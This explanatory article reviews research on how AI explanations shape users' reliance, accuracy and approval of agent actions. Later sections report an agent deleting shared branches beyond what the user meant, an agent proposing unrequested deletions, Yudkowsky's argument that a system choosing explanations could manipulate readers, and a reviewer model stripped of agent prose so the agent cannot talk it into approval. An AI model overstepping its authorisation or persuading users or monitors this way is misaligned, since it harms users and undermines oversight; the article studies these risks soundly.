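# How an AI system's explanations of its proposals affect users' beliefs and choices

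## What is an explained proposal, and how is its effect measured?

An explained proposal is an answer, prediction or action that an AI system recommends to a person, with an account of why the person should accept it or how the system reached it. The person can accept the proposal, change it or reject it. For example, software may read a scan for a doctor, or a coding assistant may suggest a change to a programmer and add a note on its purpose. Researchers in explainable AI study whether such explanations help. The results so far are mixed, even though knowing the reasons for a proposal should make it easier to spot a bad one. The results are hard to interpret partly because "explanation" and "help" each have several meanings.

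In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system proposed an answer and gave a reason, such as a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. One list includes avocados and bacon, although the plate holds apples and beets. Users can see the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, so this explanation is high in verifiability, meaning that it lets them check whether the proposal is correct. Without the list, they would have only the recommendation (yes, too much fat) and would have to judge the plate unaided.

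### Three things people call an explanation

A justification gives reasons for accepting a proposal. For example, "Bacon and avocado are mostly fat" can be a good justification even if the system didn't use that fact to reach its answer.

A report of the system's internal process is a claim about what caused the output, such as which parts of the photograph affected it or which stored examples the system matched the photograph to. The report is faithful to the degree that those were the actual causes. A faithful report need not support the proposal. If the system had relied on the colour of the tablecloth, a faithful report would mention the tablecloth, and the user would learn that there is little reason to trust the answer.

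An explanation can also describe what an action does. If the food app offers to change the week's grocery order, the user wants to know which items will be removed, what the new order will cost and whether they can still cancel it. Explaining the fat content of bacon or how the image classifier works won't answer these questions.

European Union data-protection law already gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) confirms. A second right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, covers decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems. However, the rules classifying those systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

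Explanations also differ in form. The main ones are:

- Highlighted features or image regions, which mark the parts of the input that weighed most in the output.
- Similar cases, such as four other plates that the system puts in the same category as the one in question.
- A written rationale, which argues for the proposal in ordinary sentences.
- A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer, and which the user sees in full or as a summary.

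An explanation's form does not settle which of the three meanings applies. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software flags a lung nodule as 87% likely to be malignant and supplies a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist has no answer. The map shows where the algorithm focused but not how it interpreted the tissue there. Ankolekar adds that after-the-fact reconstructions of this kind can sound plausible without matching the model's internal logic, in which case the user has a justification that looks like a report of the model's reasoning.

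### Measuring what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is reliance, meaning how often a person follows the AI's proposals. Following a wrong proposal is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following right proposals and rejecting wrong ones.

Reliance alone is a poor measure of decision quality. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI system that is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person who accepts seven of its ten proposals, which is a reliance of 70%. If the person accepts the seven right proposals and rejects the three wrong ones, their accuracy is 100%. If they accept all three wrong proposals and only four of the right ones, it is 40%.

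The two outcomes differ in discernment, the gap between how often a person accepts right proposals and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap is 100 points in the first outcome and −43 points in the second, where the person accepts 57% of the right proposals and all of the wrong ones. Most of what follows concerns discernment, because it comes closest to what people hope an explanation will improve.

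Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 77 right is overconfident by 13 percentage points. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) treats this as a problem of its own and links people's confidence in themselves to how appropriately they rely on an AI system. An explanation could worsen calibration without changing any decision, by making people surer of the decisions they make.

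Researchers disagree about how much a final decision reveals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main camps of ten studies each. One camp compares the final decision with the AI's proposal and asks whether the proposal was right. The other also takes account of what the person thought beforehand. Participants answer alone, see the proposal, and may then revise. (The remaining two studies look at how far the technology dominates its users, for good or ill.)

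There is good reason to record a person's first answer before showing them the AI's proposal. If the person already believed the plate was fatty and the AI agrees, the final answer can't show whether they relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the first answer and the proposal differ. When the person was wrong and the AI right, the person can switch, which is correct reliance on the AI, or keep the first answer. When the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Researchers can then compute how often people switch when they should and how often they keep their first answer when they should.

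But people asked for a first answer may anchor on it, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. They also note that in many real settings, people don't make an independent decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Results from the two-step procedure may therefore not apply to an app that shows its answer immediately.

Whichever procedure they use, researchers can measure what an explanation adds only by comparing the explained proposal with the same proposal unexplained. Otherwise they credit the explanation with the proposal's own effect. Buçinca and colleagues ran their food task with one group that had no AI, one that saw proposals without reasons, and one that saw proposals with reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a design that reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages, so that the effect of each can be measured separately.

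### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system, or found its explanations satisfying, is much easier than building a task with known right answers. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 collected some kind of subjective rating alongside their behavioural measures. These ratings describe attitudes, which don't always match reliance, a behaviour. A person short of time may follow a system without trusting it much, and someone who trusts a system highly may still override it because they are confident in their own judgement on the case at hand.

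Even if we could measure trust perfectly, we would not know whether it was deserved on each occasion. People can rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

The food study shows that people's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well it helps them catch an AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues compared two types of explanation: the list of recognised ingredients, and a set of four similar plates from which participants had to draw their own conclusion. The simulated system made errors on a quarter of the plates. When participants made actual decisions, they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates. This may be because the similar plates made them look more closely than the lists did, though the ratings alone cannot establish that.

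The same study casts doubt on another common shortcut, which is to test whether people "understand" a system by asking them to predict its decisions. In a separate experiment, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide, given its explanation and the true fat content. They trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, whereas the preference was reversed in the decision task. The prediction task forces people to attend to the explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decision.

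Stated intentions fall somewhere between attitude and behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", the participants' declared willingness to use the system for later decisions. It separates this from accepting particular recommendations. Ratings may well predict whether people will read explanations or keep using a product, but they don't measure whether the decisions are good.

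### What accuracy can hide

The natural alternative is to count correct decisions. This is better, but it has a trap of its own, which a little arithmetic exposes.

Take a yes/no task, where rejecting a wrong proposal always gives the right answer. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the rate at which the person accepts right proposals, and b the rate at which the person accepts wrong ones. Then:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

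The first term covers right proposals the person accepts, and the second covers wrong proposals the person rejects. Discernment is a − b.

Suppose an AI's proposals are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and a person who sees them without explanations accepts 85% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, the person accepts 68 of the 80 right ones and rejects 9 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 77%. Now suppose explanations make the person slightly more willing to accept any proposal, raising both acceptance rates by 5 points. The person then accepts 72 right proposals and rejects 8 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 80%.

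Discernment stayed at 30 points, despite the explanations' apparent success. The person now accepts more proposals but is no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Accepting every proposal unread would also have scored 80%.

| Invented case | a | b | Discernment | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 77% | 65% |
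| Both rates up 5 points | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% | 65% |
| Only b falls, by 15 points | 85% | 40% | 45 points | 80% | 72.5% |
| Person accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% | 50% |

The last column shows that the gain depends on the AI being right more than half the time. When it is right exactly half the time, raising both rates by 5 points leaves accuracy unchanged, because the user accepts as many additional wrong proposals as right ones. In general, raising both rates by d changes accuracy by d(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative below that. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result for a person who cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. If the AI is better than chance, that person's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of proposals they accept, and it never exceeds the AI's own accuracy.

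So the accuracy effect of an explanation depends partly on how good an AI the experimenters chose. This gets worse as systems improve. Writing r for overall reliance and D for discernment, the formula rearranges to:

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·r + 2p(1 − p)·D

At p = 0.8, the weight on reliance is 0.6 and the weight on discernment is 0.32. At p = 0.95, the weights are 0.9 and 0.095. So when the AI is very accurate, a study that reports only accuracy mostly measures compliance. Complying with such a system may be sensible in the average case, but that matters less if its rare errors do the most harm.

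The invented example has this problem. When both rates rose, the person accepted four more right proposals per hundred and one more wrong one (12 instead of 11). If accepting a wrong proposal does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations left the person worse off even though accuracy went up.

Some of the confusion comes from the field's vocabulary. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions from human peers, defines appropriate reliance as the chance that a decision matches the AI's correct predictions or departs from its incorrect ones, and acknowledges that this amounts to decision accuracy. By that definition, the move from 77% to 80% counts as more appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates appropriate reliance from accuracy. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing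 the same task, and divides their shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to distinguish when to follow it from when not to.

This distinction has also appeared in an experiment with real participants. Schoeffer and colleagues revisit an earlier experiment of their own in which people overrode the AI more often when its explanations highlighted gendered features, and less often when they highlighted only features relevant to the task. The explanations changed how often people overrode the AI without making them better at choosing which proposals to override.

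Outside yes/no tasks, a person who rejects a wrong proposal may still answer wrongly, as when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. The second term must therefore be multiplied by the chance that the person's replacement is right. A person with excellent discernment can still gain little from it if they have no better answer than the proposal.

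## What makes an explanation useful to the person deciding?

An explanation improves discernment only if it helps people tell right proposals from wrong ones. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the proposal. Most explanations don't, including most of those that spell out the system's reasoning. Many tasks have no easy way to check a proposal, so no style of explanation could provide one. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely produce "complementary performance", where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

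### Answers that can be checked

A completed sudoku is an example of a checkable answer. Solving it may take half an hour, but anyone who knows the rules can confirm in a minute or two that no row, column or box repeats a digit. Similarly, if an AI proposes an exit from a maze and draws the route to it, the user only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose an AI predicts that a student will fail maths in June, and explains that she has missed 40% of her lessons and half her homework. Her teacher can confirm both facts in the register and still not know whether she will fail, since some students with that record pass. A longer explanation wouldn't settle it. Fok and Weld make this point about predicting whether a criminal will reoffend, which depends partly on things that neither the person deciding nor the AI can observe.

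The same form of explanation can let a user check one answer but not another. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. In the first, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, which is enough to verify the answer. In the second, the user asks whether a film review is positive. The AI can highlight warm remarks about the special effects and wrongly answer "positive", although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted remarks really are positive, so a user who reads only those won't notice the error.

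Even in a maze, the check works better in one direction than in the other. A valid path proves that the exit is right. A path through a wall proves only that this path fails, and the exit may still be right by another route. The user then has to solve the maze from scratch and has saved no time. A small change to the question can also remove the check. If three exits all have valid paths and the user wants the shortest, a drawing of one path won't help much, whereas a drawing of the shortest path to each exit would. (Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.)

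Under their standard, a partial check can be enough. They expect that highlighting 90% of the path would still help, since it removes most of the work. They also think verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. A justification that the system made up afterwards is good enough if it lets the user confirm the answer. The numerical weights of a large linear model are faithful, but nobody could use them to check a particular answer by eye.

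### Good decisions and lucky ones

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which they call "outcome-graded" because it depends on how a decision turned out. Suppose two loan applications are identical on paper and the AI gives the same advice on both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished the two at the time.

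Some researchers prefer to judge reliance by a "strategy-graded" standard, under which it is appropriate to follow whichever party is more likely to be right, given what is known at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

The outcome-graded definition can also give a high score to a team that performs badly. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Each accepts the correct proposals and answers the rest alone. Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%, and both show near-perfect appropriate reliance.

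I would not discard outcome-based measures on these grounds.

Luck tends to average out over many cases, so we can still learn things from discernment across a whole experiment that we can't learn from judging one decision. The strategy-graded definition also has a gap, because someone who always defers to a more accurate AI satisfies it with zero discernment. Fok and Weld acknowledge that this policy can never beat the AI alone. To do better, the person has to notice something about the particular case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

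### When information is worth having

More generally, in decision theory, information is valuable only if it changes some choices and improves them by enough to justify the effort of taking it in. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none in the other two cases. With these payoffs, taking the umbrella makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above one in three.

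Suppose you put the chance of rain at 60% and take an umbrella, with an expected loss of 20 points. An explanation of the forecast is equally likely to move you to 80% or to 40%. You would take the umbrella either way, so the explanation is worth nothing to you, however interesting it is. Now suppose the explanation has a three-in-four chance of moving you to 80% and a one-in-four chance of convincing you that it will stay dry. If it convinces you that it will stay dry, you leave the umbrella at home. Averaged over both outcomes, your expected loss falls from 20 points to 7.5. The explanation is therefore worth 12.5 points to you, and it is worth reading if the effort amounts to less than that.

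Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this reasoning to AI explanations and reach a surprising result. Let x be the features of a case, ŷ the AI's prediction and z the explanation, and let R be the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. Then:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The explanation z adds nothing for someone who already has x and the prediction ŷ. The software computes z from x and ŷ, so z can't contain any information about the outcome that they lack. The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that if you can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state of the world, the original signal is at least as useful for every decision. Someone with x and ŷ can produce z, and someone with all three can ignore z, so the two sets of information are equally useful. By the same argument, if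 x includes everything the model used, even the prediction adds nothing.

Unlike real people, the ideal decision-maker knows how often every combination of features goes with every outcome, and never misreads a scan or runs out of time. The result therefore implies that explanations are useful because of human limits. They can help people who would otherwise miss something in the case or fail to act on what they know. But someone who knows nothing about either the task or the AI has no basis for judging an explanation, unless it directly states how likely the prediction is to be right.

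This suggests finding out what people miss before designing explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies this way. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

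In the fake-review study, however, highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval that overlaps heavily with the one for real highlights. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so much of the gain may have come from something other than the highlights' content. People may have accepted more of the AI's answers, which raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more often than not.

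Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. A general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it may help people make better use of what they already know. Fok and Weld's claim is too strong if "verify" means proving an answer right or wrong, but the two accounts are close if it includes anything that helps a person judge how likely the answer is to be right.

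Some direct evidence supports explanations that target what people miss. In the paper with the umbrella example, Guo and colleagues modify SHAP, a common method that divides credit for a prediction among the input features. Their version highlights the features that bear on what the prediction adds to people's own decisions. In a crowdsourced experiment, people who saw this version alongside standard SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw standard SHAP alone.

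### Checking has a price

An explanation can let people check an AI system's proposal, but they may still not check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right.

A simple version of the idea is that a person should check a proposal when

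q × L > c

where q is the chance that the proposal is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. (This assumes that checking always catches the error.) An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes c much smaller. When the task is easy anyway, or the explanation takes as long to read as the task takes to do, there is little to save.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the proposed exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

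The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large mazes it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. When the explanation instead listed the steps in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.

A follow-up made the errors easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.

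In a further study, 114 people also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This fits the inequality, because if an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always catches the error is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. In the last study, people could trade part of their reward for explanations. They gave up about 17 more credits (out of 100) in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

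These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every wrong explanation contained a visible error that participants needed no expertise to recognise, which is rare in real explanations.

I'm also wary of how easily the account absorbs failures.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would help in medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. They had also stopped two earlier studies, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, when no large effect appeared early on. Their explanation was that people could skim even the longer passages, so the hard version wasn't hard. That is plausible, and many participants reported skimming. Still, a theory about effort is much easier to test if researchers measure how much effort each task takes before they see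 the results.

### A test with sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to everyday chatbot use. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with real chatbots. Theta was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

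The first two columns below give the rates at which people accepted Theta's answers. The other columns follow from the accuracy formula, and the last one assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates if Theta were right 90% of the time.

| Answer shown with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment | Accuracy if p = 0.5 | Accuracy if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
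| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from Theta. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as we would expect if sources help by letting people check the answers.

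Discernment starts negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations brought it closer to zero because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, but they don't report a significant difference between the two increases. The last column also shows why sources alone may not be the best choice with a more accurate system. With only sources, people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones than when they also have an explanation.

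Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. This comparison isn't randomised, and people who click may be more careful in general. Answers that involved opening a link also took about twice as long, so the low rate of opening links is what the cost-benefit account would predict for a low-stakes online task. In a smaller study, where 16 people thought aloud on a video call with a researcher, the rate of checking sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment.

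Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

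One reason may be that an explanation can make an answer easier to check while also making it seem less likely to be wrong, so people see less need to check it. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, adding an explanation raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

### Uses beyond the single decision

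People may want explanations for reasons other than checking an answer, such as learning from the system, holding its owner to account or contesting a decision. Fok and Weld accept this and limit their claim to explanations meant to help with individual decisions. They list debugging, regulatory audits, legal rights to explanation and the discovery of new knowledge as uses that call for different kinds of explanation.

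If an AI system forecasts that a student will fail and cites her poor attendance, the explanation doesn't let anyone verify the forecast. But she can point out that the attendance register is wrong because she was in hospital for three weeks, and an auditor might use the same explanation to ask whether the system treats illness as truancy. Both need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the factors the system actually used. If the system relied on her postcode instead, a persuasive explanation based on attendance would lead her to contest the wrong thing and the auditor to miss the problem.

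The value-of-information approach covers some of these uses, because contesting a forecast and flagging a faulty model are also decisions. Guo and colleagues tried it on an audit of whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described patterns active inside the model. Showing the five most important patterns raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but showing only one made no difference. However, the auditor was another language model rather than a person, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do.

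Learning from explanations is harder to measure because the benefit comes later. A doctor who studies an AI's reasons today may read scans better next month without the AI's help, and an experiment that scores only today's decisions would miss this. Accountability can also matter when an explanation doesn't change anyone's choice. Someone refused a loan may be owed the reasons even if they can do nothing about them, and neither verifiability nor the value of information explains why.

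## What does a user need to know before approving a proposed action?

Whether a factual answer is right doesn't depend on who asked for it, but an action can suit one person and harm another, even when the system gives both of them the same true reason. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites) to speed up her order-history page. The agent asks for permission to delete all orders from before 2020, because a smaller database loads faster. She could confirm that this reason is true and still not know whether to approve the deletion.

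Her decision depends on how much the deletion would help, what it might cost her and what else she could do. If B is the benefit of an action, q the chance that it causes some harm and L the size of the loss, its net value is:

B − q × L

A user should approve a proposed action only if its expected net value is higher than that of the best alternative, including doing nothing, which has a value of zero. Suppose an AI system proposes deleting a user's old orders. The deletion is worth $300 to her, and there is a 2% chance that a tax inspector will ask for the orders. If not having them would cost her $50,000, the expected cost is $1,000 and the deletion has a net value of −$700. If she can restore them from a backup for $200, the expected cost is $4 and the net value is $296, which is better than doing nothing.

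The agent could instead add an index, a sorted lookup list that makes searches faster. Suppose the index is worth $400 to her and costs $50 in lost sales while the shop is offline. Its net benefit of $350 makes it the better choice, but she couldn't discover that from the agent's stated reason alone. An owner who would lose more sales while offline might reasonably choose the deletion.

To measure how well users tell right proposals from wrong ones, researchers need a standard for which proposals are right. A maze provides one because it has a correct exit. For a staff rota or a loan, researchers first have to decide whose aims count, which makes approval harder to study. Some of the best-known experiments on proposed actions have no such standard.

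### What a request can contain

Agents often ask for approval by showing the command they want to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects on the files. Even a short command can be uninformative, since someone who approves `python3 setup.py` agrees to run whatever code that script contains.

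A useful approval request describes the proposed action's effects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of people without software backgrounds, groups permissions by everyday consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. Its prompts describe the action without recommending approval.

A one-line version for the shop owner might read: "Delete 48,000 orders from before 2020 to speed up the order page. You can't undo this after 30 days." A full version could contain the following.

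| Content | Full version of the agent's request |
|---|---|
| What the agent will do | Delete 48,000 orders from before 1 January 2020, and the 3,100 refund records attached to them, from the live database. |
| Expected effects | The order page should load in about four seconds instead of six. Customers will no longer see these orders in their accounts. |
| Rejected alternatives | An index would bring the page below one second, but the shop would be offline for ten minutes. |
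| Uncertainty | The agent hasn't checked whether the accounting software uses these records. |
| Reversibility | Last night's backup contains everything. The hosting company erases backups after 30 days. |
| Link to the user's instructions | You asked for a faster page. You didn't ask for any deletions. |

The one-line version is enough to stop an owner who knows she needs the records, but it leaves out the index, which she could install at three in the morning when nobody is shopping. The 30-day limit also matters, because if the tax inspector writes next year, the backup will be gone and she will face the $50,000 loss again.

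Suppose an AI system proposes deleting 48,000 orders from a database to reduce loading time, and says the orders are backed up. The user can check some of these claims before she approves the deletion. She could run a query that counts the matching orders without deleting them, and restore a single order to test the backup. Reading the explanation won't verify the predicted loading time, but she could try the deletion on a copy of the database. A preview or trial run of an action may therefore be more useful to her than a better-written argument for it.

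Even the shortest approval request should include whether the user can undo the action, because a harmless action and a disastrous one can look alike on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, describes a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, because the user can fully undo it. Deleting rows from a production database, which a business uses for its live operations, scores 7.

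The last row of the table covers the less obvious risk that the agent does more than the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reason such as "you asked me to clean up" can make the deletion sound authorised without showing that the request covered the shared branches.

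### Can a system summarise its own plan?

The table assumes that the agent can fill it in honestly and well. In 2012, two writers on AI risk disagreed about how much that assumption leaves out.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both use the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its probable intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well.

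Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for an AI tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argued that such software has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception. He also thought that choosing an action and carrying it out were separable steps in almost all modern software, so programmers could leave out the instruction to act. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and explain why.

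Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute, didn't deny that this might be the best design, but he argued that "summarise this calculation in a user-friendly manner" was one of the hard parts. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could show you a pawn move you needed to make to avoid losing, but the real reason for the move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people couldn't confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

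If the designers require the plan to be understandable, the system has to model its user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose between explanations on that basis. Yudkowsky argues that this choice is also an optimisation and can go wrong like any other. If the system scores explanations by whether the user's resulting beliefs are accurate, it may favour predictions that come true because the user has read them. In his example, adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, reads that death is certain, and ends his life. If the system instead scores explanations by how good the outcome is, a false explanation that leads to a "good" outcome scores well.

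He also pointed out that planning software can't examine every option. Even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. The list of rejected alternatives in an approval request therefore includes only those the search reached. If the shop owner's agent never considered an index, it can't give her a reason for rejecting one.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome this sort of difficulty with good interfaces. Yudkowsky brought up the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be far harder to examine than a map. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did. Neither had evidence on that point, and they moved on to whether analogies with existing software were useful at all.

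Much of the disagreement depends on how the system produces the summary. Karnofsky's argument is persuasive when a fixed rule derives the summary from the calculation, as with a line on a map or a count of the rows a command would delete. It is weaker when a language model writes the reasons, especially if its developer has trained it on what readers approve of. That training selects explanations partly for their effect on the reader, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

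Anthropic built an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by asserting that "this target is definitely agent-owned". When the developers left in the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions. They added both kinds of text at once, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from that of the tool output. People may also react differently than a model does.

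### Reasons that people like but don't act on

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a hospital reviewed changes that software suggested to a month's rota, such as giving a nurse the day off instead of an early shift. Twelve of them were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that came with a short reason ("reduction of overstaffing") and six that didn't, in varying order.

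Participants accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions when given reasons and 4.44 when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .729). Their confidence was also similar, at 5.75 with reasons and 5.69 without on a seven-point scale. Yet 11 participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and five reported being more willing to act on the advice, while three never noticed the reasons.

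Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. When the screen showed reasons for the advice, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. They may be right, but the shares could also have shifted because there was more text to read. The researchers found no reliable change in the number of seconds people spent on the rota.

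More importantly, the study didn't score which suggestions were good, so choices could have improved or worsened without changing the total. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect.

The reasons also gave little information. Each named only the staffing problem or broken rule that the change would do most to fix, which is one expected effect and leaves out the rest of the table. Participants wanted the system to take account of things it didn't know, such as colleagues' wishes about their shifts. A planner who knows that a nurse has swapped into an early shift to attend a school play needs more of a reason than "overstaffing", and a longer explanation of the overstaffing probably won't persuade them.

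Uncertainty was harder to convey than reasons. In another part of the study, the software drew a shaded band around its forecasts of staffing needs and absences, with a wider band for a less certain forecast. Many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even though an explanatory note was available. Their confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of seven when the bands appeared. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, while another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A request for approval could therefore state what might go wrong and what the user could do about it.

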